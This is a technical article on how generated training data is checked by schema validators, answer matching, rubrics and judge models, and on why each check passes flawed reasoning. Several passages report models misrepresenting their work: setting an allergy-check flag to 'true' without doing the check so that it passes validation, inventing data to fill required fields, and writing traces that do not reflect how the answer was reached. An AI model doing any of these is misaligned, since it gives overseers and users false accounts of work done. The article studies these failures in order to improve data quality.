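# Limits of judge models, rubrics and schema checks for validating training data

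## How generated training data is checked before use

Developers now train language models on many examples written by other language models. The model that writes the examples is the generator, and the model that trains on them is the student model. A single generated data set can contain trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. This is far more than people could read, so developers use automatic checks to decide what to accept or reject in most cases. Some checks are ordinary programs, and others use a judge model, a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or accept another model's output.

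The trace is the hardest part of a training example to check. It is the written reasoning before an answer, or the recorded steps of an agent (a model that uses tools such as a terminal or a browser). A trace is valid when each step is correct and the steps together support the answer. The student model usually trains on the whole trace, but many checks cover only part of it, so an example with a right answer and wrong reasoning can pass.

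### Where the examples come from

Developers often use a stronger model to write solutions to existing problems. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes reasoning data made this way. Kimi K3 wrote the solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote the answers to competitive-programming problems. Developers also use models to rework existing text. For the same project, translation models translated English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.83 trillion tokens.

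Tasks themselves may be synthetic. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes creating tasks by planting bugs in working code. The team kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it in place and passed again once it was removed, which gave them roughly 800,000 tasks. A larger Qwen model was the teacher model for the agent traces in the training data.

A student model can also generate its own training data. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interlock*, had two Qwen3.6 models attempt 3,278 synthetic office tasks five times each, then trained each model on 8,957 of its own accepted attempts. In this method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the check largely determines what the model learns, because rejected attempts are left out of training.

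### Four checks and one small example

A tank holds 60 litres and loses 5 litres a minute, so after 8 minutes it has lost 5 × 8 = 40 litres and has 60 − 40 = 20 litres left. Suppose a generator solving this problem writes 5 × 8 = 30, then 60 − 30 = 20. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer of 20 litres is right.

A schema check is a program that passes or fails a record based on whether it has the required fields, types and structure. NVIDIA used one for an earlier model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), to discard examples that contained a tool call but no definition of the tool. The tank record passes a schema check if it has a question, a trace and a number in the answer field, because the program does no arithmetic.

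An answer match compares the final answer with a known one. The tank record passes this check too, because its final answer of 20 matches the known answer. Code can be checked by execution, where a program runs the output and tests what it does. Execution might not catch the error in the tank record. A script that computes 60 − 5 × 8 from the question also gets 20, and only a script that evaluated every line of the trace would fail the record. Some answer matching requires a model's judgment. For one set of visual-reasoning traces, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports exact matching for structured answers, but the teacher model judged whether free-form answers were equivalent to the reference. NVIDIA required a reported confidence of at least 0.90. If the judge is wrong about equivalence, the result of the check is wrong too.

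A judge model reads only what its prompt includes, and it can return a number, a preference or a verdict, often with an explanation. A judge that is given only the tank question and the answer will pass the record. A strong current judge that is also given the trace and instructed to check the steps would catch an error this simple. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) includes a prompt for this purpose, which states that a solution can be flawed even if its final answer is correct and instructs the judge to find the earliest flawed step. The flawed step is harder to find in traces longer than the tank example.

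A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. A judge model usually marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the results into a score. If the criteria for the tank example are a correct answer, a stated unit and visible working, the record gets full marks despite its calculation error. Adding the criterion "every calculation is correct" would let the judge mark the error, but whether the record then fails depends on that criterion's weight.

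Errors in a model's reasoning sometimes cancel out. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases from a small Qwen3 model into types. In one example, the model computes x = −5 instead of 5, but its answer is still correct because the question asks for the absolute value of x. Another type is unsound derivations that reach the correct number by coincidence.

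Developers usually combine several checks, starting with those that take the least compute. In *CRAFT* (2026), which concerns an agent that queries data by writing code, developers first removed code that did not run, then outputs that were empty or lacked a requested figure. A group of judge models then looked for mismatches between the request, the plan and the code. These checks reduced more than 100,000 generated traces to 15,100. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on weather reporting, uses a single rule that requires the answer to earn full credit and be valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data) with finite values, and the server to have recorded a call to the tool needed for the question. The server record screens out correct guesses made without calling that tool, but it does not show that the model used the result properly.

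### Three forms of judging

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They used GPT-4 and other models of the time to grade chat assistants, not to filter training data. Three forms of judging matter for data checks, and developers can add a reference answer to any of them.

In direct scoring, the judge rates one candidate on a scale. *FineInstructions* (2026) used Flow Judge, a small 3.8-billion-parameter model, to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and kept those rated 4 or higher. NVIDIA's translation pipeline for twelve Indian languages scored translations from 0 to 100 and kept those with 75 or more; the model rewrote weaker translations and scored them again. A scale can also have just two values. The filtering prompt in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026)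 has the judge read a complete agent trace and return KEEP or DROP, with a warning that final success or failure is not enough to decide whether the trace is worth training on.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. The Qwen team sampled n answers to each request and ranked them by having a specially trained judge compare all n(n−1)/2 pairs, which means 28 comparisons for eight answers. A comparison also doesn't establish that the winner is valid. The faulty tank trace may well win against a trace that ends in 25 litres, despite its fault.

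The remaining form is a verdict per criterion. Hao and colleagues gave their judge access to a terminal, so that it could open the files an agent had produced and run scripts on them. It returned pass or fail for each required criterion, and they kept a trace only if every one passed (along with any separate quality threshold that the task set). Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphForge*, combined the verdicts into a single number instead:

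Q = (Σ wₖaₖ − Σ λⱼvⱼ) / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of a desired criterion and aₖ is the fraction of it that the trace meets, from 0 to 1. For each prohibited outcome, vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds evidence of it and 0 if not, and λⱼ is the penalty. Programs first checked that the promised files existed and had the right structure. A trace then needed a Q above 0.90, and 2,169 traces from 3,638 tasks passed. A trace that wholly misses a criterion with 5% of the weight can still have a Q of 0.95 and pass, whereas the Interlock rule rejects a trace for a single failed requirement.

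### What developers do with the result

The simplest way to use a check's score is to set a threshold, as most of the filters above do. Developers can also rank outputs by score. In best-of-N selection, they sample N outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Su and colleagues combined the two methods in a later training stage. Their model attempted each of 2,000 tasks four times, and they kept the best attempt at each task only if it scored above 0.95 and passed some further filters. This left 462 attempts.

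Developers can also use judgments to build preference pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They then train the student model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), covers judges that label and filter data for this kind of training. A wrong verdict pushes the student towards the flawed answer and away from the sound one.

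In reinforcement learning, the check scores each answer the student model produces, and training uses that score as a reward to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this way to judge mathematics and science answers, and *Autodata* (2026) describes rubric criteria that a Kimi model scores 0 or 1, with 0 as the default in doubtful cases. A filter's mistake puts a bad example into a fixed data set, whereas a mistaken reward makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs. Results about judges used for reward therefore do not carry over directly to judges used as filters, and many of the best studies of judges cover neither use, because they tested judges as graders.

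### A current filter in detail

*LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models for Chinese law. Their training examples began as court documents from the previous five years. A generator worked through each case in stages, such as finding the facts, identifying the issue and retrieving the relevant law. Further prompts then merged the reasoning from these stages into one argument and reworded it so that it no longer cited the material the generator had looked up.

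The filter came after all this rewriting. Simple rules removed truncated or incomplete responses, duplicates, and text that mixed too much English into the Chinese. A judge model then read each prompt, reasoning and answer together and gave scores from 1 to 10 on six dimensions:

- reasoning quality, meaning logical validity, completeness and legal soundness
- consistency within the reasoning
- consistency between the reasoning and the answer
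- conciseness
- language and style
- an overall score for the sample's value as teaching material

Samples that scored below 7 on any of them were discarded. The remaining samples and open general-purpose data made up a fine-tuning set of 500,000 samples.

Because the rule uses the lowest score, good style cannot make up for poor logic. This is stricter than using an average, but it protects against bad reasoning only as far as the judge can recognise it. The tank trace is short and fluent, and its answer follows word for word from its last line, so five of the six dimensions would give a judge little reason to fail it. The result depends almost entirely on the score for reasoning quality, and in law a judge would need to know the statute to give that score properly. Li and colleagues describe the judge only as "a general LLM", and their account of the filter does not include how many samples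 it removed.

### How often a check is wrong

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of flawed examples it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound examples it rejects. Someone about to train a model will also want to know the residual error share, which is the share of accepted examples that are flawed. This share depends on the generator as well as the check.

Real traces show how the three differ. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper studied models as monitors of reasoning and did not filter training data, but its counts apply equally well to a filter. Of the 237 traces, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. A perfect answer match would reject the 83 and pass the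 24. Its false acceptance rate would be 24 out of 107, or 22%, and its false rejection rate would be zero. It would keep 154 traces, of which 16% would be flawed. The figure of 24 is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of those traces. The paper reports sensitivity and specificity, which are one minus the false acceptance rate and one minus the false rejection rate.

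Developers more often publish an agreement rate, which is harder to use. In *ANCHOR* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, human annotators agreed with the automatic verifier on 87 of 100 sampled traces. That number does not separate bad traces accepted from good ones rejected, so neither error rate can be calculated from it alone. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that a GLM-5.2 judge kept 2,871 of 4,413 generated traces and that, on a sample of 100, GPT-6 Sol reached the same overall decision 91% of the time. This is decent evidence that the choice between those two judges mattered little, but it cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

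### Error and bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong verdicts, judgment error and judgment bias. An error occurs when the judge misestimates how well a response does its task because the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability. The paper's example is a judge that prefers a response giving 7 as the square root of 36. Bias is a systematic shift in the verdict when irrelevant features of the response or its context change but its quality on the task does not. A judge might favour the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 once the response attributes it to an impressive-sounding book.

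Error and bias require different tests. Comparing a judge's verdicts with correct labels reveals errors. To find bias, an experimenter has to change only an irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues measure bias on cases that the judge first decided correctly, so that inability does not count as bias. A judge that passes the tank trace because it cannot multiply 5 by 8 has made an error. If it rejects the bare trace but accepts the same two lines when they come with a confident tone and a textbook citation, it is biased, because it could already do the arithmetic.

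## What schema, format and answer-matching checks establish

Each automatic check covers only some of the ways a structured record can fail. The record below stores the faulty tank solution as JSON. Its schema requires all six fields, whole numbers for the three quantities and a unit from a fixed list.

```json
{
  "question": "A tank holds 60 litres and loses 5 a minute. How much is left after 8 minutes?",
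  "start": 60,
  "lost": 30,
  "trace": "5 × 8 = 30, then 60 − 30 = 20",
  "answer": 20,
  "unit": "litres"
}
```

The record passes the schema check and the answer match. The table lists the faults that a record like this can have, with the simplest check that catches each one.

| Fault | Example | Simplest check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | The closing brace is missing | JSON parser |
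| Broken structure | The answer sits inside another field | Schema check |
| Wrong type | "answer" is the word "twenty" | Schema check |
| Missing field | There is no "unit" | Schema check |
| Wrong value | "answer" is 25 | Answer match |
| Contradictory fields | "lost" is 30 but "answer" is 20 | A custom rule that start − lost = answer |
| Invalid trace | 5 × 8 = 30 | None of the above |

A formatting error can hide a schema error. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) put a schema in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and checked their replies with Pydantic, a Python validation library. Of the 1,126 replies that failed, 681 had a Markdown code fence around the JSON, which a strict parser cannot read. Once Verma stripped the fences, 327 of these replies (48%) passed. The others also broke the schema, mostly with text over the length limit. A strict parser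 used as a data filter would have thrown out 327 records that fit the schema, only because of the fences.

JSON Schema, the standard language for describing such records, cannot express contradictions between fields, so catching them requires a rule written in code. Such a rule catches the error in the tank record, where 60 − 30 is not 20, but only because the lost water has its own field. If that number appeared only in the text of the trace, the rule could not check it. The rule also misses wrong numbers that agree with each other. A record with 30 litres lost and 30 left passes the rule, and an answer match is needed to reject it.

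Values can also be correct but in the wrong place. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) describes model-written JSON that keeps every value and passes syntax checks but has some records under the wrong parent. A schema check would also accept a tank record with its starting and final volumes swapped, because both are whole numbers.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can prevent most structural faults while the model is writing. A language model produces one token at a time, drawn from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule, which in simplified notation is:

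p_C(sₜ) = p(sₜ) · 1[sₜ is allowed] / Zₜ

Here p(sₜ) is the model's own probability for the next token, given everything before it. The bracketed term is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the correct answer is 20, and at the answer field a model gives "twenty" a probability of 0.5, 20 a probability of 0.3 and 25 a probability of 0.2, each as a single token. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes "twenty" and Zₜ is 0.5. Dividing by Zₜ raises the probability of 20 to 0.6 and that of 25 to 0.4. The output must now be a number, but the odds of the right number over the wrong one are still 3 to 2.

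### Retries

The other common remedy is to return the validator's error message to the model and ask again, which works well for format. In Amit Verma's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed strict validation on all 475 of its first attempts, but produced valid records for 451 of them within three retries. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, used the same method on clinical records from three small open models and raised schema compliance from 89.0% to 99.0%. Nearly all the failures were differences in notation, such as "BD" where the schema required "BID" for twice daily. Neither study measured whether the content was correct.

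A retry requires an error message, and a well-formed wrong value does not trigger one. If the tank record wrongly gives 25 as its answer, the schema check passes it and the loop ends. The content of the message also matters. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had models play text-based games and found that most of the benefit of detailed feedback came from listing the permitted alternatives. A validator can list the permitted units for a tank record, but it could list the permitted answers only if it already contained the correct one.

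Retries can introduce false content. Shen's schema included flags recording that someone had checked for allergies and drug interactions, and it accepted only the value "true". A model that correctly wrote "false" would get an error message, and the easiest fix would be to change the flag without doing the check.

### How often valid records are wrong

Several studies have measured the gap between valid structure and correct content. They tested the output models generated and did not filter training data, but a schema filter would check the same kind of records.

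*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in their replies with a reference. On 5,000 text records, the models with more than 97% schema compliance got between 17% and 25% of values wrong. (The paper gives the range as 17% to 31%, but the upper figure is for GPT-OSS-20B, which complied only 85.8% of the time.) GPT-5.4 complied 99.97% of the time but got 17.5% of values wrong, and 48.6% of its records matched the reference completely. The whole-record figure is more relevant to training data, because developers usually keep or discard a record whole.

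These error rates are somewhat too high because the benchmark requires exact matches. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and a correct list in a different order loses marks. Under a softer measure that gives credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7%. Other errors are clearly real, such as when a model gave a target market of 25 to 35 years where the meeting transcript said 15 to 35. Singh and colleagues also tested constrained decoding with three models on meeting transcripts, and the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

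The gap between validity and correctness can be much wider for weaker models. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), four open models turned 300 synthetic restaurant requests into structured orders. With the schema enforced, every record was valid, but GPT-OSS 120B got 81.3% of the orders right and Gemma-2-2B got 2.0%. When one customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3-30B-A3B ordered both with avocado. Enforcement raised Llama-3.1-8B's schema validity from 68.7% to 100%, while its share of correct orders went from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

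Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in tool calls. Constraining Qwen3-8B raised its format validity from 0.845 to 1.000 and its accuracy from 0.520 to 0.575. The accuracy gain probably came from calls that were already correct in substance but badly formatted. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls without the constraint, and adding it did not change their accuracy.

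Most of these models are small or have since been replaced, so current generators may well make fewer errors. A schema check would still miss the errors that remain.

### When the schema adds errors

A strict schema can make the accepted data worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models of under two billion parameters on short reasoning tasks. With a request for JSON in the prompt, 61.5% of outputs were schema-valid. With an enforced schema that held only the answer, all outputs were schema-valid, and the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

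A schema check would accept 615 of 1,000 prompt-only outputs, and 495 of those (about 80%) would be wrong. It would accept all 1,000 constrained outputs, and 889 would be wrong. Constraining the outputs therefore gives the developer slightly fewer sound examples (110 instead of 120) and nearly 400 more flawed ones. Without the constraint, many of those errors would have come in broken records that the schema check removes.

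It is not fully clear why enforcing a schema lowered accuracy in Ray's tests. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits that answer, so something else must have differed. One possible cause is that an answer-only schema leaves the model no room to work through the problem. On Ray's arithmetic tasks, nearly all the correct prompt-only answers came in replies that broke the schema, which may mean that the models were calculating outside the JSON. This does not explain Ray's calendar test, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote fully valid records with and without enforcement, but its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Most of the errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A mask should hardly affect output that is already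 valid, so details of the decoding software may be responsible. SmolLM2, one of the three models in the main test, became more accurate under the schema.

Results for larger models conflict. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that six open models reasoned less accurately when asked for structured output, and that most of the loss came from the request itself, before any masking. Three newer closed models showed almost no loss from the request. Luv Verma found the reverse on three open models, where the request made little difference but enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 percentage points. The studies broadly agree that letting the model reason freely and putting the result into the required format afterwards is a remedy. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. A data pipeline can do the same by having the generator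 write its trace as plain text and building the record in a later step.

Required fields cause a different problem when the source lacks the information to fill them. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed thirteen models a social-media post with like and reply counts but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction 2% of the time when it answered in prose, but in all 40 trials when the schema required a sentiment field. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 40 times and explained why in prose, which broke the format. A schema filter would therefore have discarded all of Haiku's refusals and kept all of GPT-5.5's invented reactions.

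GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions when given an "insufficient evidence" option, but the nine open-weight models still invented them in 60 to 100% of trials. *Padding to k* (2026) similarly reports that open-weight models pad their lists when a minimum length is required.

### Answer matching

An answer match checks the value itself, which a schema check does not, but it requires a known correct answer. It passes lucky guesses as well as faulty traces like the one in the tank record. On a true-or-false question, a generator that guesses at random is right half the time, so over four attempts it has a 94% chance of passing at least once.

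Answer matching can also reject correct solutions, because a program first has to find the final answer in the generator's text. Luv Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B solutions to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the text gave an accuracy of 90.4%, while a looser rule that looked for certain phrases gave 54.6%. A filter using the looser rule would therefore have discarded more than a third of the solutions because of how it extracted the answers.

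After extracting an answer, the program has to recognise whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a widely used rule-based matcher on answers from a small DeepSeek model. Of the 226,000 responses that the matcher marked wrong, about 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. This figure is fairly reliable, because a response counted as correct only if two other language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of the matcher's errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality.

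The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false rejection rate, which also depends on how many correct answers the matcher accepted. Rejected examples can therefore include many correct answers. The share also varies by source, and in one source of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were mistaken. A filter like this would shift the training data towards problems whose answers are easy to match.

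Xu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, where the matcher supplies the reward. Early in training, the matcher marked every attempt wrong on about 50% of problems, while the language models did so on 35%. Their training method learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when every attempt scores zero. Having a small model recheck the rejected answers raised pass rates on mathematics benchmarks by up to 10%. A data filter could also recheck rejected answers, but this would not catch flawed traces that had already passed.

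### Where these checks are useful

Schema checks and answer matching are a sensible first stage in a pipeline because they take little compute, their results are repeatable, and a pass has a definite meaning. An answer match is also strong evidence that the answer itself is correct when the reference is reliable and there are many possible answers.

Developers can make these checks more useful by designing the record carefully. Putting intermediate results in their own fields allows rules like the one that caught the subtraction error in the tank example, and allowing empty values lets a generator follow the schema without inventing missing information. The gains from such rules may be modest. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, added task-specific validators to a system that already produced fully valid records with GPT-4o mini. Average quality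 rose from 0.920 to 0.933 on routing support requests and from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions, but did not change on database queries.

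## Why a judge accepts wrong reasoning

Schema checks and answer matches do not examine the steps of a trace, so developers who want sound reasoning in their data usually add a judge model. A judge can catch errors that the other checks miss, but it also passes many flawed traces, for several reasons. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where experts or programs can identify the wrong steps. Nearly all of it concerns judges used as graders rather than as data filters, but both uses involve the same kind of decision about the same kind of text.

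### Validity and faithfulness

A trace can be unfaithful as well as invalid. It is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the information the model relied on, and treats faithfulness separately from validity.

A trace can be valid or faithful without being both. Suppose a model has memorised that the answer to the tank problem is 20, and writes 5 × 8 = 40 and 60 − 40 = 20 only because solutions usually look like that. Its trace is valid but unfaithful. The faulty tank trace is invalid, but it is faithful if the model used its wrong value of 30 to reach 20.

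A capable judge that knows the subject can detect the invalid trace from the question and the trace alone. Reading the unfaithful trace does not reveal the problem, because a model that really did the calculation could have written the same words. Nwadike and colleagues describe a test for this, but it requires running the generator, so a judge that reads stored records cannot use it. An experimenter changes a step that should affect the result and checks whether the answer changes. If the experimenter replaces 40 with 35 in the tank trace and lets the model finish, a model that relies on the step should answer 25. A model that still answers 20 probably did not need the step, though it may also have noticed the change and corrected it.

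A small model can answer correctly while writing a reasoning trace that is unrelated to the problem. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained one model on word problems paired with solutions to unrelated problems. It correctly answered 82% of new problems in the same length range, but every trace it wrote was about some other problem. A model trained to give only the answer scored 88%, so the traces evidently did not help. These traces were invalid as well as unfaithful, and any attentive reader could reject them because they name quantities that are not in the problem.

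For a data filter, the validity of the reasoning matters more than whether it reflects what happened inside the generator, because the student model trains only on the text. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking validity mechanically where possible, such as by verifying arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls, and treating a judge's rubric scores as weaker evidence.

### How often correct answers have invalid traces

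Puduppully and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of a small GPT-2, only on valid traces. The word problems came from iGSM, a synthetic grade-school math dataset in which a program has access to every quantity and how each depends on the others. Training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test set, with 4,096 problems at each length, also included longer ones. A program, not a judge model, checked whether each step used quantities already defined in the trace, took the right inputs and did the arithmetic correctly.

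| Operations | Correct answers | Of these, with an invalid trace | Share of correct answers | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% | 18.3% |

An answer match would keep every correct answer, so the fourth column also gives the residual error share for that check. The generator and the check are the same in every row, but the accepted data gets much worse once the problems are longer than those in training. This is awkward for developers, who often want synthetic data on the problems their generator finds hard.

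At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces (384 of 750) had correct form and arithmetic and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In one example, a step should add a manatee's salivary glands to its other organs. There are 21 glands, but there are also 21 manatees in each marsh. A trace that adds the manatees instead of the glands still gets the right total, so a reader who checks only the sums won't notice the error.

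The 31.6% figure is not an estimate for current generators, because the model was small and the benchmark keeps only remainders after division by 23, which makes lucky answers common. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. But large models have the same problem to some degree. The share was 16% in the physics traces from Yeadon and colleagues.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, sampled 200 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems and compared a check of the final answer with GPT-5.4's verdict on the whole proof. The two agreed only 73% of the time. A sound proof should end in the right answer, so most of the disagreements were presumably right answers with faulty or incomplete proofs. Such solutions would make up roughly a quarter of the sample, under a standard that counts a missing justification as a fault.

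### A correct answer taken as proof of the steps

A right answer is some evidence that the steps are right, but a judge may give it too much weight. Training can build this mistake into a process reward model, a judge trained to score each step of a solution. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. In the tank trace, a generator that continues from "5 × 8 = 30" and writes "60 − 30 = 20" reaches the right answer, so the false first step counts as good by this measure. Human labels for individual steps avoid the problem, but they are expensive.

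Giving a judge the known answer can make it rely more on whether a solution's final answer matches. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge of solutions to 19 hard problems. Half of the solutions had the right final answer. Among those the judge accepted without seeing the known answer, 60% had the right answer, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. With the known answer in the prompt, the figure rose to 92%.

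The same kind of help barely improved the judging of proofs. In a set of 204 olympiad proofs, only 22.9% of those the judge accepted were sound, and adding a grading rubric raised this to 24.5%. Both figures are low partly because few proofs in the set were sound. Mahdavi and colleagues explain that a judge with the known answer only has to compare two answers, without checking the calculation. In a data filter, a reference answer can therefore make a judge look far more reliable without making it any better at finding a trace like the faulty tank solution.

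These results are consistent with the explanation but do not rule out other causes. A direct test would give a judge the same flawed steps twice, once with the right final answer and once with a wrong one, and compare how often it marks the steps as wrong.

### A problem the judge cannot solve

Judges miss more errors when the mathematics is too hard for them. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent olympiad-level problems and 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or depended on an earlier mistake. Hard2Verify tests 29 judges, including process reward models.

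One task in Hard2Verify is to find the first wrong step, if there is one. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on sound examples and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. GPT-5, the best judge, scored 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench, an older benchmark with mostly easier problems and weaker models generating the solutions. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

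For a second task, in which the judge labels every step, the published scores reveal what the weak judges did. Let A be the share of correct steps that a judge accepts and R the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The paper gives their ordinary mean B and their harmonic mean F, and the two rates follow from these:

A, R = B ± √(B(B − F))

Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. Its B of 54.3 and F of 18.4 give rates of 98% and 10%. The higher rate must be A, the share of correct steps accepted, because Pandit and colleagues report that weak judges mark nearly every step as correct. The lower rate is the share of wrong steps rejected. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 accepted 86% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 56% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21%.

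The ranking of the judges roughly followed their ability to solve difficult problems, which suggests that a judge needs some minimum solving ability, but it does not have to be able to write the whole solution. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own solutions, on most problems they labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

Lack of ability cannot be the only cause, because strong judges still make mistakes when given the solution. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B, a considerably weaker model, had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, a false acceptance rate of 15%. A filter using these verdicts would have kept only flawed proofs. According to the paper, neither including a reference solution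 in the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts fixed the problem, though it gives no separate counts for either remedy.

Newer judges should do better on the same proofs. On the 382 competition problems that Petrov and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, wrote acceptable solutions to 93.4%, compared with 41.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, a judge in several of these studies. But generators are improving too, and their errors are becoming harder to find. On Hard2Verify, judges most easily caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three generators. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, both missed the largest share of errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who upgrades the judge and the generator together may therefore gain less than the judge's own improvement suggests.

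### Fluent reasoning

Showing a weak judge the reasoning behind an answer can make its verdicts worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this with 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. Judges decided whether each answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with Qwen3-8B's reasoning as well. The paper gives mistakes as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into false acceptance and false rejection rates.

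| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, with reasoning | False rejection, answer only | False rejection, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning misled Qwen3-8B badly. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B changed in the same direction, so Qwen3-8B's preference for its own writing is unlikely to be the main reason. Tu and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake, and give the example of a question about a Green Day music video. The generator placed the song on the wrong album, then reasoned coherently from there to the wrong person. A judge model that lacks the relevant facts has little basis for rejecting such a consistent chain.

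Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find errors, and the share of wrong answers among those it accepted fell from 51% to 31%. But it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, perhaps because it found faults in the reasoning behind them. Those rejections are mistakes if the goal is to grade answers, but some may have been right if the goal is to filter training traces. The study did not label the reasoning steps, so it can't show which ones were.

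Well-written reasoning can mislead strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the answers, every judge accepted more of them after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues attribute this to reasoning that looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. Their judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so a judge that works through the question before deciding may be harder to mislead.

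In a further experiment, Tu and colleagues changed the flow of the reasoning but not the answers by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. At the start of the reasoning, these sentences cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. At the end, they lowered the rates only to 39.2% and 86.0%. An irrelevant opening doesn't make the answer wrong, though it might reasonably make a reader suspect that the author was confused.

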